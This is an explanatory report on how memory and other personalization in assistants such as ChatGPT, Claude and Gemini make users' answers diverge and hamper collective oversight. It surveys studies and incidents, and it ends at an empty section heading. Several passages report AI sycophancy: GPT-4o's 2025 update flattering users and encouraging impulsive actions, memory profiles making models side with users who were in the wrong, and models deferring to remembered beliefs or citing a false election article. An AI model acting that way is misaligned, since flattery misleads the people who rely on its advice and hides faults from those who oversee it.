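# Personalized AI assistants and the loss of shared experience that public oversight depends on

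## Personalized assistants and oversight by ordinary users

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that answers questions and carries out tasks in response to ordinary language. Many assistants now adapt to each user by drawing on notes about the user, earlier conversations or the user's standing instructions, so the same words typed into two accounts can produce different results. Developers offer this personalization as a convenience, but it also matters for oversight, which means noticing what a system does wrong, confirming that it is wrong, and getting someone to correct it. Users do part of this work, much of it by telling one another what happened to them.

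Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to log in to their own accounts, paste in a fixed set of prompts, and copy the replies into a survey. One prompt was a college medicine question with four possible answers, only one of them correct. The replies covered all four. Take two participants who got different letters. At least one of them has a wrong answer, but neither can tell who, and neither can tell what sort of error it is. It could be bad luck that would vanish on a second try. It could be a weakness in the model that anyone might run into, or the effect of something in that one person's account. (The researchers deliberately chose questions on which answers varied even without any user history, so luck is a live possibility.)

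The two users are worse off when a question has no correct answer. Another prompt asked for company recommendations. Tesla came up 93% of the time with a bare model that had no user history, but only 35% of the time through people's own accounts. A list without Tesla may suit its user better or worse, and the user can't tell which from the list.

### What an assistant is, and why its answers vary

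An assistant is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, explain that the model outputs a probability for every possible next word. After "Someone opened the", for example, "door" gets a high probability and "chair" a low one. A separate step picks one word and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Developers turn a model into an assistant by training it further and connecting it to tools. Gabriel and colleagues use "assistant" only for a system whose function is to plan and carry out actions on a user's behalf, in line with that user's expectations. In everyday speech, the word also covers a chatbot that only answers questions.

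An assistant usually picks each word partly by chance, so a person who asks the same question twice will often get two different texts. The texts can still differ when chance is switched off. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He reports asking an open model, set to always pick the most probable word, for 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). After that, 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

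The answers differed because a server handles many people's requests in one batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different total, which occasionally changes which of two nearly equal words the model picks. When He substituted calculations that ignore batch size, all 1,000 answers came out identical, though more slowly. On an ordinary server, then, the wording of one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server.

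Because an assistant's answers vary by chance, two people who each ask a question once and compare answers can't tell whether their assistants really differ. To show a difference, each would have to ask many times and compare the spread of the answers, which hardly anyone does.

Personalization adds another kind of variation. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025) defines it as changing a system based on information about individual users or groups of users. Either the user or the company may initiate it, and the user may not be aware of it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) gives one reason for wanting it: with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference." The most consequential method so far is probably memory, which uses stored information about a user in later conversations. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw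 on all of a user's past chats, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*.

In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes uploading a photo of a dog and asking ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. ChatGPT added the costume, but also a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", which he had not asked for. When he asked about the sign, ChatGPT cited the photo's setting and his earlier mention of Half Moon Bay. Memory also spoiled his test of whether a model could work out where a photo had been taken, because his earlier chats had revealed the town, and he had to start again.

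Willison's spoiled experiment points to a practical difference between chance and personalization. Users can detect chance variation by asking again, but a difference that comes from memory may persist however often they ask from the same account. They may then assume the assistant behaves that way for everyone, and would need a second account or another person to find out otherwise.

### Developers, outside examiners and users

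Developers have the best view of their own systems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before a release: standard sets of test questions, staff who use the new model and judge how it feels, safety tests, and a trial with a small number of users. An update to GPT-4o went through all of these checks in April 2025 and proved markedly sycophantic, flattering people, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. Some testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the test scores looked good and the trial users liked it, so OpenAI released the update. It began withdrawing the update within days.

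Regulators and researchers examine assistants from the outside. Regulators can make rules and punish violations. Researchers mostly rely on algorithm audits, which are systematic tests of how a system behaves, often by people who cannot see its internals. Auditors may survey users, send a system many queries, or set up fake accounts to see how it treats different kinds of people. Someone has to decide in advance what an audit will look for.

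Ordinary users come across a system's faults while using it, without deciding in advance what to check. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) uses its title phrase for the ways users detect and investigate such faults, and it collects 15 cases. In one, the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson noticed that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although she had the higher credit score and they filed joint tax returns. Neither limit would have looked wrong on its own. Collective scrutiny by many ordinary users consists mainly of comparing what the system does for each of them, sharing fixes and spotting anomalies.

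Comparing experiences often starts with someone asking "is it just me?" In August 2026 the journalist Graham Barlow was chatting with ChatGPT about a television series when it used a stronger swear word than any he had typed. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* reports that Barlow's colleagues had seen the same thing and that a quick search turned up two Reddit threads about it. Barlow then knew he wasn't the only one, but not why it was happening. He had used milder swear words earlier in the chat, so the assistant might have been matching his tone. Hi-News.ru's *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться. Что с ним произошло?* (2026), a Russian report on the same wave of complaints, noted that the swearing coincided with a new model for free users. It suggested that new rules of behavior or adaptation to the individual might be the cause, though OpenAI had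 confirmed nothing.

A fix that one user shares will help another only if they have the same problem. During March and early April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to separate changes. One lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, which users could undo with a single command. Another introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning for the rest of any session that had been idle for an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. A user who posted the command would have helped people with the first problem. People with the second would presumably have tried it, seen the forgetfulness continue, and perhaps concluded that the tip was worthless.

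To spot an anomaly, users need a sense of what is normal. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. One goblin in one answer is harmless, and a reader may even enjoy it. But after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated and found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. Someone who sees only their own conversations has little chance of telling whether a habit is common to the model or was picked up from them.

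### The argument in five premises

The case for worrying about personalization and public oversight runs as follows.

1. Some faults come to light only when people use an assistant in earnest.
2. Finding those faults takes comparison between users.
3. Comparison works only if the assistant behaves similarly for different users, or if they can see how and why its behavior differs.
4. Personalization makes the behavior less similar and leaves the differences out of sight.
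5. Collective scrutiny therefore weakens, unless something replaces it.

Premise 1, that some faults appear only in use, is a modest empirical claim. The argument needs a stronger version, that such faults keep appearing and are serious enough to matter. Shen and colleagues give reasons to expect this. Testers may lack the background to recognize a harm, and people use products in ways nobody planned for. They cite a team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from an image captioning system and learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". The stronger version would be false if developers' tests regularly caught, before release, the faults that users later reported. Testing methods change, so conclusions from 2021 may not hold for long.

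Premise 2, that finding such faults takes comparison, is also empirical, and it is surely not true of every fault. Without anyone's help, Willison noticed a sign he hadn't asked for. The premise is most plausible for faults like the Apple Card's, where each result looks acceptable by itself and only the difference between results is wrong, and for faults so slight or rare that one person would dismiss them. Refuting it would mean reviewing many faults that surfaced after release and showing that lone users, or the company's own monitoring, had found nearly all of them. Shen and colleagues lend the premise some support, suggesting that user audits may be most powerful when people with diverse experiences discuss what they see. But in most of their cases, those people were looking at more or less the same system.

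The claim that comparison needs similar behavior or visible differences (premise 3) is closer to a point of logic. If two people get different results and don't know what else differed between them, they can't infer much about the cause. How much similarity or visibility is enough is an empirical question. A clear counterexample would be a group of users who tracked down a common fault even though their symptoms differed and none of them could see the others' configurations (the model version, instructions, memory, tools and settings behind each person's assistant). The Claude Code affair is a possible counterexample, but the evidence is mixed. The changes reached different users at different times, Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce the problems, and Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. Yet Anthropic says that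 users who sent in feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find the faults. Personalization played no part in the affair, so it tests only this premise.

Premise 4 makes two empirical claims, and either could be false while the other is true. The claim about similarity would be false if answers from different people's accounts varied no more than repeated answers from one account. Wang and colleagues' figures for Tesla suggest a large gap, but they compared people's accounts with a bare model, and a chat product may differ from a bare model in other ways besides knowing about the user. The claim about visibility would be false if people could readily see what had shaped an answer, which depends on the product's design. Willison could browse and delete the notes that an earlier version of ChatGPT's memory kept. The version he objected to in May 2025 used a summary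 of past chats, which he could see only with a special prompt that another user had shared.

In September 2026, Becca Caddy reported in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* that Reddit users disagreed about whether ChatGPT still flattered people. They may have been judging the same behavior by different standards. They may also have been accurately describing different behavior, since OpenAI had said after the 2025 episode that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

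Premise 5, the conclusion, is itself an empirical claim. It would be false if users of heavily personalized assistants found faults as quickly as users of uniform ones, and one of the earlier premises would then have to be false too. It could also be true but matter little, if outside audits, new product features or the developers' own records exposed faults just as well. In the goblin case, the records helped considerably. OpenAI searched its traffic and found, through a comparison no user could have made, that the optional "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

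## How an assistant is fitted to one person

Nearly all personalization works by changing the text that a shared model receives. Loomba and Leong (2026) stress in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that telling an assistant something almost never alters the model. The model doesn't retain even a single conversation, so each time the user writes, the harness (the software around the model) resends the earlier messages, or a summary of them, with the new one. The harness can also add facts from last month's chats or from the user's email.

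### From the keyboard to the model

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, shows ChatGPT answering one question with and without memory. A diver asks what to buy in order to use TTL, a kind of automatic flash control, with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gave a general checklist and left the diver to work out which parts would fit together. With memory, it named the diver's camera, waterproof housing and two kinds of flash, and recommended one trigger by its product number. (OpenAI chose the example to promote the feature.)

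Several kinds of personal information can reach the model along with a user's question, including style settings. ChatGPT has a menu of personalities, and OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes further settings for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji that carry over from chat to chat. OpenAI warns that a saved memory, such as a preference for serious answers, may override part of a personality's style, so two people who both picked "Friendly" may get answers that differ in friendliness.

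Custom instructions are standing directions that a user writes once. Vonk (2026) found in *Which AI assistant?* that ChatGPT allows 1,500 characters of them on a free account and 5,000 on a paid one. If the diver wrote "I only buy used gear" a year ago, the model still receives that sentence today. OpenAI says that edits affect only future conversations.

Memory adds what the diver told ChatGPT in other chats, which is how the camera and housing got into the answer. Connected accounts can supply things the diver never typed into a chat. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists uploaded files and apps such as Gmail among the possible sources, depending on the user's plan and region. As of March 2026, Google let eligible subscribers connect Gemini to their email, calendar, files, photos, search history, and YouTube history.

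Assistants also receive account and device data. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Gemini always collects location data, by default only a general area, to answer questions like "What's the weather?" The summary Willison extracted from ChatGPT in May 2025 included his phone model, his subscription and the average length of his messages. It also listed 30 of his last 121 messages as good interactions and 9 as bad.

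Personal details may also affect an assistant's web searches. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may use memories to write the search query, for instance by adding a dietary preference to a search for restaurants. Two people who type the same words can then get answers based on different web pages.

### The four stages of memory

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents software for testing how the parts of a harness affect an assistant, including how memories affect its choice of news sources. To vary memory precisely, Hagar splits it into four stages: contents, retrieval, representation and delivery.

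An assistant's memory of a user consists of stored records. Claude saves notes under separate topics while the user chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. ChatGPT compiles its records in the background from many chats and revises them as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" later becomes a note about a past trip. The records can include guesses. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, describes such a log as containing "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks where to buy a sponge cake for a friend, after which the memory system wrongly records that the allergy is gone.

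Retrieval selects the records that go with a particular question. One common method turns each record into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A request for dinner ideas can then bring up the gluten allergy without mentioning it. Products differ in what triggers retrieval. In 2025 Willison contrasted Claude, whose model decided when to look up past chats, with ChatGPT, which added details of them to the start of every conversation. OpenAI now says that ChatGPT looks for relevant context when it is likely to improve a response.

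Representation means turning the chosen records into text. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that ChatGPT has moved from a list of separate facts to a prose profile with sections such as work, hobbies and travel. The wording may matter as much as the facts. Willison's summary contained the sentence "User is an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans." He had presumably mentioned pelicans often, but the software added the word "avid", which the model treats like any other instruction or fact. Sampson and Bogen describe another method, user modeling, which compresses a person's behavior into a string of numbers instead of text, and they warn that it can be hard to tell which traits the numbers capture.

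Delivery is how the text reaches the model. The harness can put it among the developer's instructions, in a file, behind a tool the model has to call, or in a hidden message just before the user's question. Hagar's experiment put a sentence or two in a hidden message, with no instructions on how to use them. Position can matter, because models sometimes overlook information in the middle of a long text. In *How ChatGPT stores memories about you*, deepakness relays an outsider's reconstruction of the order in which ChatGPT's model receives text: general instructions, session details, facts about the user, a summary of recent chats, the current chat and the new message.

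For the diver, the assembled text might look like this, in invented and much shortened form:

> You are a helpful assistant. The user is in California and is using a phone.
>
> Style: less warmth, no emoji.
>
> The user's standing instructions: Keep it short. I only buy used gear.
>
> From memory: The user has a Sony A1 II camera in a Nauticam housing, with Inon Z-330 flashes, and mostly photographs small animals close up.
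>
> What do I need to buy for TTL?

The diver typed only the last line today. Any of the four stages could have caused a bad answer. Reading the list of memories on the settings page checks only the contents. Even if the list is accurate, the harness may have picked an irrelevant memory for this question or worded a relevant one misleadingly.

### Training a model for one person

Developers could also personalize the model itself. Many of them already train assistants with a reward model, a separate program that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Ordinarily the score depends on the question $x$ and the answer $y$. A personalized reward model, $r(x, y, u)$, also depends on $u$, which stands for one user or a group of similar users. Developers would fit it to that user's choices between pairs of answers, usually by assuming that

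$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1, u) - r(x, y_2, u))}}$$

Equal scores then mean even odds, and the odds grow with the gap between the scores. The assistant, written $\pi$, gives each possible answer a probability. Developers would train it to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, u)}\big[r(x, y, u)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, u) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

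This is the average score of the assistant's answers minus a penalty for moving away from the shared model, $\pi_0$. The KL term measures how far the probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for a given move.

The choice of $\beta$ therefore limits how much two users' assistants can differ. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, which the shared model gives equally often, and one of them scores a point higher for a particular user. A perfectly trained assistant would give that user the higher-scoring answer about 52% of the time when $\beta$ is 10, 73% when it is 1, and practically always when it is 0.1.

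Giving every user a full copy of a large model would be very expensive, so developers could keep the shared weights (the numbers a model learns in training) fixed and train a small addition for each person. One standard method replaces a table of weights $W$ with $W + B_u A_u$, where $B_u$ and $A_u$ are much smaller tables for user $u$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B_u$ has 8 columns and $A_u$ has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536, or about 0.4% as many.

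No developer of a leading consumer assistant is publicly known to train separate weights or a separate reward model for each user. Sampson and Bogen found in 2025 that developers mostly used such training for groups of users or subject areas, though they thought it conceivable for a single account. Training for each user would make people's assistants harder to compare, because people can read an assistant's notes about them but not its weights.

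Companies train on users' chats to improve the model that everyone shares. This is easy to confuse with using a person's chats to personalize their own assistant, partly because one setting has sometimes controlled both. In October 2026, Google's "Keep activity" setting both saved a person's Gemini chats and allowed Google to train on them. Bonggolto (2026), in *You can now keep your Gemini history without feeding Google’s training pipeline*, reports that Google separated saving from training in November.

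### Differences that are not personal

Two people can also get different answers for reasons unrelated to who they are. One reason is chance, and another is the load on the server, as in the Feynman experiment. Different kinds of chips can have a similar effect because they may round or add numbers differently.

Companies also release features to some accounts before others, and they test new versions on one group while another keeps the old one. OpenAI gave its new memory system to paying users in the United States first and planned to reach free users over the following weeks. Releases don't always match the announcement. Google officially limited Gemini's memory summary to adult subscribers in the United States, but *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the feature worked on a free account abroad, where it appeared in the browser but not in the mobile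 app.

One product name can also cover several models. A company may route easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a stronger model, and Google lists learning how to route requests as one of its uses of Gemini data. The model behind a name can change over time. Hagar's software therefore records both the model the researcher requested and the one the provider reports, and it can shuffle the order of the trials so that researchers don't mistake an update halfway through for an effect of memory.

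Users have no such records. Asking the same question in a chat without personalization can reveal the influence of memory or custom instructions, but an account usually stays in the same trial group, so odd behavior caused by a trial will appear in that chat too. Location can also mislead users, because it may keep affecting answers after they have switched memory off. Those answers are still personalized, since location is information about the user.

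### Defaults and controls in late 2026

Memory is now a standard feature. Vonk compared ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity in September 2026 and found that all five offered it to free users, though sometimes in a limited form. The three largest developers' help pages describe these arrangements:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it can draw on** | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, connected apps | Notes from chats; on paid plans, searches of past chats | Past chats, saved instructions, connected apps, location |
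| **Default** | OpenAI gives none for personal accounts | Memory on for all personal plans; sensitive topics off | Varies with eligibility and settings |
| **What users can inspect** | A summary, and sources under some answers | Every remembered topic, and each search of past chats | An editable summary, for eligible users |
| **Off switch for one chat** | An "Unpersonalized" temporary chat | A memory switch, before the first message | A personalization switch, as of March 2026 |

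Claude's memory is on by default for members of most organizations that joined on or after October 31, 2026, while members of older organizations have to turn it on. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* quotes Google as saying that connecting apps to Gemini is "off by default", though its headline suggests that Gemini repeatedly asks users to turn the feature on. Claude does not store notes about health, religion or politics unless the user opts in, while Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats whenever its memory is on.

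The off switches don't all remove the same things. ChatGPT's "Unpersonalized" option excludes memories, custom instructions and plugins, although OpenAI may still use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. Claude's switch covers memory and past chats, so a user's standing instructions presumably still apply. Gemini's switch excludes past chats, standing instructions and connected apps. Google also offered a "Try without personalization" button that regenerates an answer. Of these controls, the button comes closest to showing users how personalization changed a particular reply, although some of the difference between the two versions will be due to chance.

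Users can also inspect more in some assistants than in others. Claude's settings list everything in its memory. ChatGPT's summary is deliberately partial, and OpenAI cautions that the sources listed under an answer may not include every factor that shaped it. Those sources disappear when a user shares a conversation through a link, so a friend who opens it can't see which memories went into the answer.

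## How much answers to the same question differ between users

A hand-picked example like OpenAI's diver can't show how much answers differ between ordinary users. To measure this, researchers either ask the same question from many people's accounts or give one model different sets of memories. With both methods, they also need to know how much the answers would vary without personalization.

### Eight hundred accounts, 13 prompts

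Wang and colleagues recruited their 800 participants in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The ChatGPT users used GPT-4o mini and the Gemini users used Gemini 2.0 Flash, small models from 2024 and early 2025 that are now well out of date. Nine of the 13 prompts asked for five suggestions each, on subjects like movies, restaurants, credit cards and college majors. Of the other four, two were college medicine questions and two asked whether someone's excuse was ethically acceptable.

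The researchers compared this field evaluation, which ran through people's own accounts, with an offline evaluation that repeatedly sent the same prompts to the same models without any user history. On all nine requests for suggestions, people's accounts produced more varied lists. Patagonia followed the same pattern as Tesla, appearing in 91% of the offline lists of companies but in 37% of the lists from people's accounts. On the multiple-choice medicine questions, some participants got answers that the model never gave offline. These were exam questions (one concerned a mutated strand of mouse DNA), so the spread is a sign of shaky knowledge, not of medical advice tailored to different patients.

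Some features of the study may have affected how much the answers differed. The survey asked ChatGPT users to make sure memory was on and invited them to fill in custom instructions, so their accounts may have been more personalized than usual. Half of the people who started the survey never finished it. When the researchers checked 32 working links to participants' chats, four contained earlier conversation, although participants had been told to start a new chat each time. A bigger problem is that each participant asked each question only once, so the results can't show how much one account's answers would have varied between tries.

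To study the effect of personal information separately, the researchers simulated users by adding text before each question. The text was either a stranger's chat history or a short profile, which might describe a small-town mayor with eight grandchildren. The models answered 514 questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, with ten simulated users of each kind. Their scores varied by a few percentage points, roughly the gap between first and fifth place on a public ranking of models. Gemini scored lower with every simulated user than it ever did without one.

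Individual answers changed more than the totals did. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one of the ten users with chat histories an answer that it had not given in ten tries without any history. Chance must account for part of this. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 5% of the time. The probability that this answer is missing from the first ten tries but turns up in the next ten is

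$$0.95^{10} \times (1 - 0.95^{10}) \approx 0.24$$

even if nothing about the user has changed. The right yardstick would be a second batch of ten tries without history, which would turn up some new answers too.

### The product's share of the gap

Part of the Tesla gap may come from the chat product, which brings its own instructions and tools even to a brand-new account. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), researchers opened new ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accounts, gave all the accounts with each provider the same visible settings, and put every question in a fresh chat. Test scores from the bare models still proved an unreliable guide to scores in the products. (Even this comparison may include some differences between model versions.)

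How much a model's answers differ between direct access and a product like ChatGPT depends heavily on the model. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that Grok 4.1 Fast consistently scored a pseudo-scientific claim at about 75 through direct access, but under the same model name on the web it scored the claim 0 in 13 of 15 runs. GPT-5.2 Chat's average scores on the web and through direct access were less than three points apart. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), GPT-4o referred people to help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through direct access, while GPT-5's behavior differed much less between the two.

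Carefully matching settings doesn't remove every difference between ChatGPT and direct access to the same model. In *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), researchers copied ChatGPT's settings as closely as they could, but every GPT-5.4 Thinking answer in ChatGPT opened with a short note on its approach, and none did with direct access.

So the product alone might explain anywhere from very little to most of Tesla's 58-point drop. The simulated users offer indirect evidence about the rest, because they involved no chat product. The invented profiles tended to spread the suggestions even more widely than the real accounts did, so personal information can produce a spread of that size. It may not have done so in the 800 accounts, because the model received a profile with every simulated user's question, whereas some participants may have had few memories or none. A more direct test would ask the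 same account each question several times with personalization on and several times with it off.

### One remembered sentence

Hagar ran a test along these lines in October 2026, using software he controlled instead of real accounts. Six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. Every search returned the same ten articles: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, plus one that advanced a false or unsupported claim. The models had no memory of the user in one condition and a single memory, such as "The user identifies as a Republican," in each of nine others. Hagar ran every combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 trials.

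Every answer with a memory had a matched control, an answer without memory from the same model to the same question, with the articles in the same order. Within such a pair, only the memory and chance can make a difference. A single pair can't separate the two. Over many pairs, though, chance pushes some differences up and others down, so it tends to cancel out of the average, while a steady effect of memory remains. For each model and memory, Hagar calculated

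$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{q=1}^{5}\frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=1}^{10}\left(y_{qr}^{\text{memory}} - y_{qr}^{\text{none}}\right)$$

where $q$ is the question and $r$ the repetition. For memories about a favorite publisher, $y$ is 1 if that publisher was among the first three sources in the answer and 0 if it was not. Hagar then averaged the results for the six models.

That average will rarely be exactly zero, even if memory does nothing. To see how large it could get by chance, Hagar randomly swapped the labels "memory" and "no memory" within pairs and recalculated the average, repeating this 100,000 times. If memory makes no difference, the labels are arbitrary and the real average should look like a typical shuffled one.

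The memories about publishers had by far the clearest effect. A memory that the user liked to read a particular publisher raised that publisher's chance of being among the first three sources by 33 percentage points for left-leaning and centrist publishers and by 39 points for right-leaning ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, for example, put the chosen right-leaning publisher among its first three sources in 8% of answers without the memory and 58% with it. If these rates were the same for all five questions, two users without memories who asked the same question would differ by chance in whether that publisher was among their first three sources about 15% of the time. If one of them had the memory, they would differ about 57% of the time.

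The two companies' models reached this result in different ways. The Claude models cited about seven of the ten articles, so a favorite publisher was usually already on the list and just moved up. The OpenAI models cited about three, so a favorite publisher often replaced another one. Two Claude users who read their answers to the end would therefore see more sources in common than two users of the OpenAI models.

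Political memories had smaller effects. Hagar scored the first three sources by subtracting the number of left-leaning articles from the number of right-leaning ones and dividing by the number of sources, which gives a figure between −1 and 1. Without memory, all six models leaned somewhat left. The Republican memory moved the score right by 0.125, the equivalent of replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about every fifth answer. The Democrat memory moved it left by 0.035, which could be chance. (The sources already leaned left, so there was less room to move.)

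Two other memories listed the user's job as college professor or real estate broker. In the United States, professors are among the most Democratic occupational groups and brokers among the most Republican, so a model might have guessed the user's politics from the job. Neither memory had a significant effect. The broker's score moved slightly left, and the margin of error includes at most a very small shift to the right.

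The last control was a memory with no bearing on elections: "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk." It tested whether having any memory at all changed the answers. Averaged over the six models, it had no detectable effect on any of five outcomes. Claude Opus 5.5 did move further right with the houseplant (0.133) than with the Republican memory (0.073), but this could be chance. Hagar reports two significant results among the 30 comparisons (five outcomes for each of six models), and one or two would be expected by luck at the usual 5% threshold.

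A memory that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity shifted the sources to the right about as much as the Republican memory did. It also raised the share of answers that cited the false or unsupported article by an average of 6.3 points, but the change varied widely between models. The share rose from 24% to 54% for Opus 5.5. It rose for one of the other two Claude models and fell for the other, by amounts that could be chance, and the three OpenAI models never cited such an article. These shares include answers that cited the article to criticize it.

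The effects could be smaller in real products, because one sentence may matter less among dozens of other memories. They could also be larger, because Hagar held the search results fixed, whereas in ChatGPT memories can also shape the search.

### Taking the user's side

Memory can also make an assistant more sycophantic. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, asking whatever they normally would. The researchers then gave five models the students' conversations and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. In each case, the forum's readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the person was in the wrong.

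Without any background, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers 30% of the time. A memory profile summarizing a student's chats added 45 percentage points. It added 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference to GPT-5.1. For the three affected models, the full chats added much less, between 2 and 12 points. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) similarly reports that three memory systems produced more sycophancy than plain chat history did, partly because of the step that extracts memories from chats. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize that accompanied their profiles may matter more than the personal details.

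The researchers also tested machine-written conversations that were as long as the students' own but contained nothing about the students. These added 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, compared with 25 for the students' real chats. For Gemini, they added 9 points, compared with 12. Much of the apparent adaptation to the user in these two models may therefore be a side effect of long conversations.

Sycophancy can increase without making users' experiences differ. If memory makes an assistant reassure everyone, people who compare its advice on the same dilemma will all find it reassuring, and may assume it normally responds that way. Answers diverge when users start from different positions, as when two roommates describe the same quarrel and each assistant sides with its own user.

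A second test by Jain and colleagues comes closer to measuring how much answers differ between users. The students rated how well explanations of US policy matched their own politics. The match improved by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when the model could work out a student's views from the chats. GPT-4.1 Mini's guesses were at least roughly accurate for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%.

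In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report much higher failure rates. They gave 18 models sets of invented memories and asked questions whose answers should not depend on the user's beliefs. The median model deferred to the user's remembered beliefs or traits in about 98% of cases. In a separate set of questions, irrelevant memories distorted the median model's answers in 53% of cases. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates, at 59% and 4%.

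These figures don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that would make models fail, and counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers went wrong. A 53% failure rate therefore means that between 22% and 53% of single answers failed. When the researchers gave the models randomly swapped memories, failures from irrelevant memories fell to between a half and a twelfth of their former level, so the content of a memory mattered more than its presence, as with the houseplant.

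Personalization can make an assistant warmer without making it more agreeable. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), personalized models offered more emotional validation in every setting. Their independence of judgment increased when they gave personal advice, stayed about the same when they judged moral conflicts, and decreased in debates. Two users may therefore both be right when they agree that their assistants have become friendlier but disagree about whether the assistants have become less willing to contradict them.

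### Different signs of the same identity

An assistant can pick up a user's race or gender from an explicit statement, a name, a dialect or the style of earlier chats. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether these cues all have the same effect. They sent 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. For each request, they measured how much adding a cue changed the model's answer.

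Different cues to the same race changed the answers in only partly similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.66 (1 would be a perfect match). When the researchers used the same type of cue for Black and White users, the correlation was 0.98. The type of cue therefore affected the answers more than the race it signaled. One reason is that a dialect changes the wording of the question and a chat history lengthens the prompt, and either can affect an answer without the model inferring the user's race. The models identified Black users as Black from chat history less than 2% of the time.

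The direction of a difference between groups could even flip depending on the cue. In eight of the study's nine combinations of model and type of advice, one cue produced more "yes" answers or higher salaries for Black users than for White users, while another did the reverse.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of cue on seven models and found correlations between cues of 0.91 to 0.96. This looks nearly opposite to what Tonneau and colleagues found, but the paper correlated the answers themselves, while Tonneau and colleagues correlated the changes in the answers. Most of an answer depends on the question, so answers can stay very similar overall while the small part that depends on the user varies a lot from cue to cue.

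Conclusions about bias changed with the cue that signaled a user's demographic group. Weeber and colleagues made 24 comparisons between demographic groups for each cue. The groups differed significantly in only one comparison when the model found the user's name among its standing instructions, in nine when it had real people's earlier chats, and in 20 when users stated their age, gender or race in the message itself.

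Users who compare answers can't assume that people like them get the same treatment. One woman may have told her assistant her gender, while another may have given only her first name. If the two get different answers, neither answer shows how the assistant treats women in general.

### Large, small and undetectable differences

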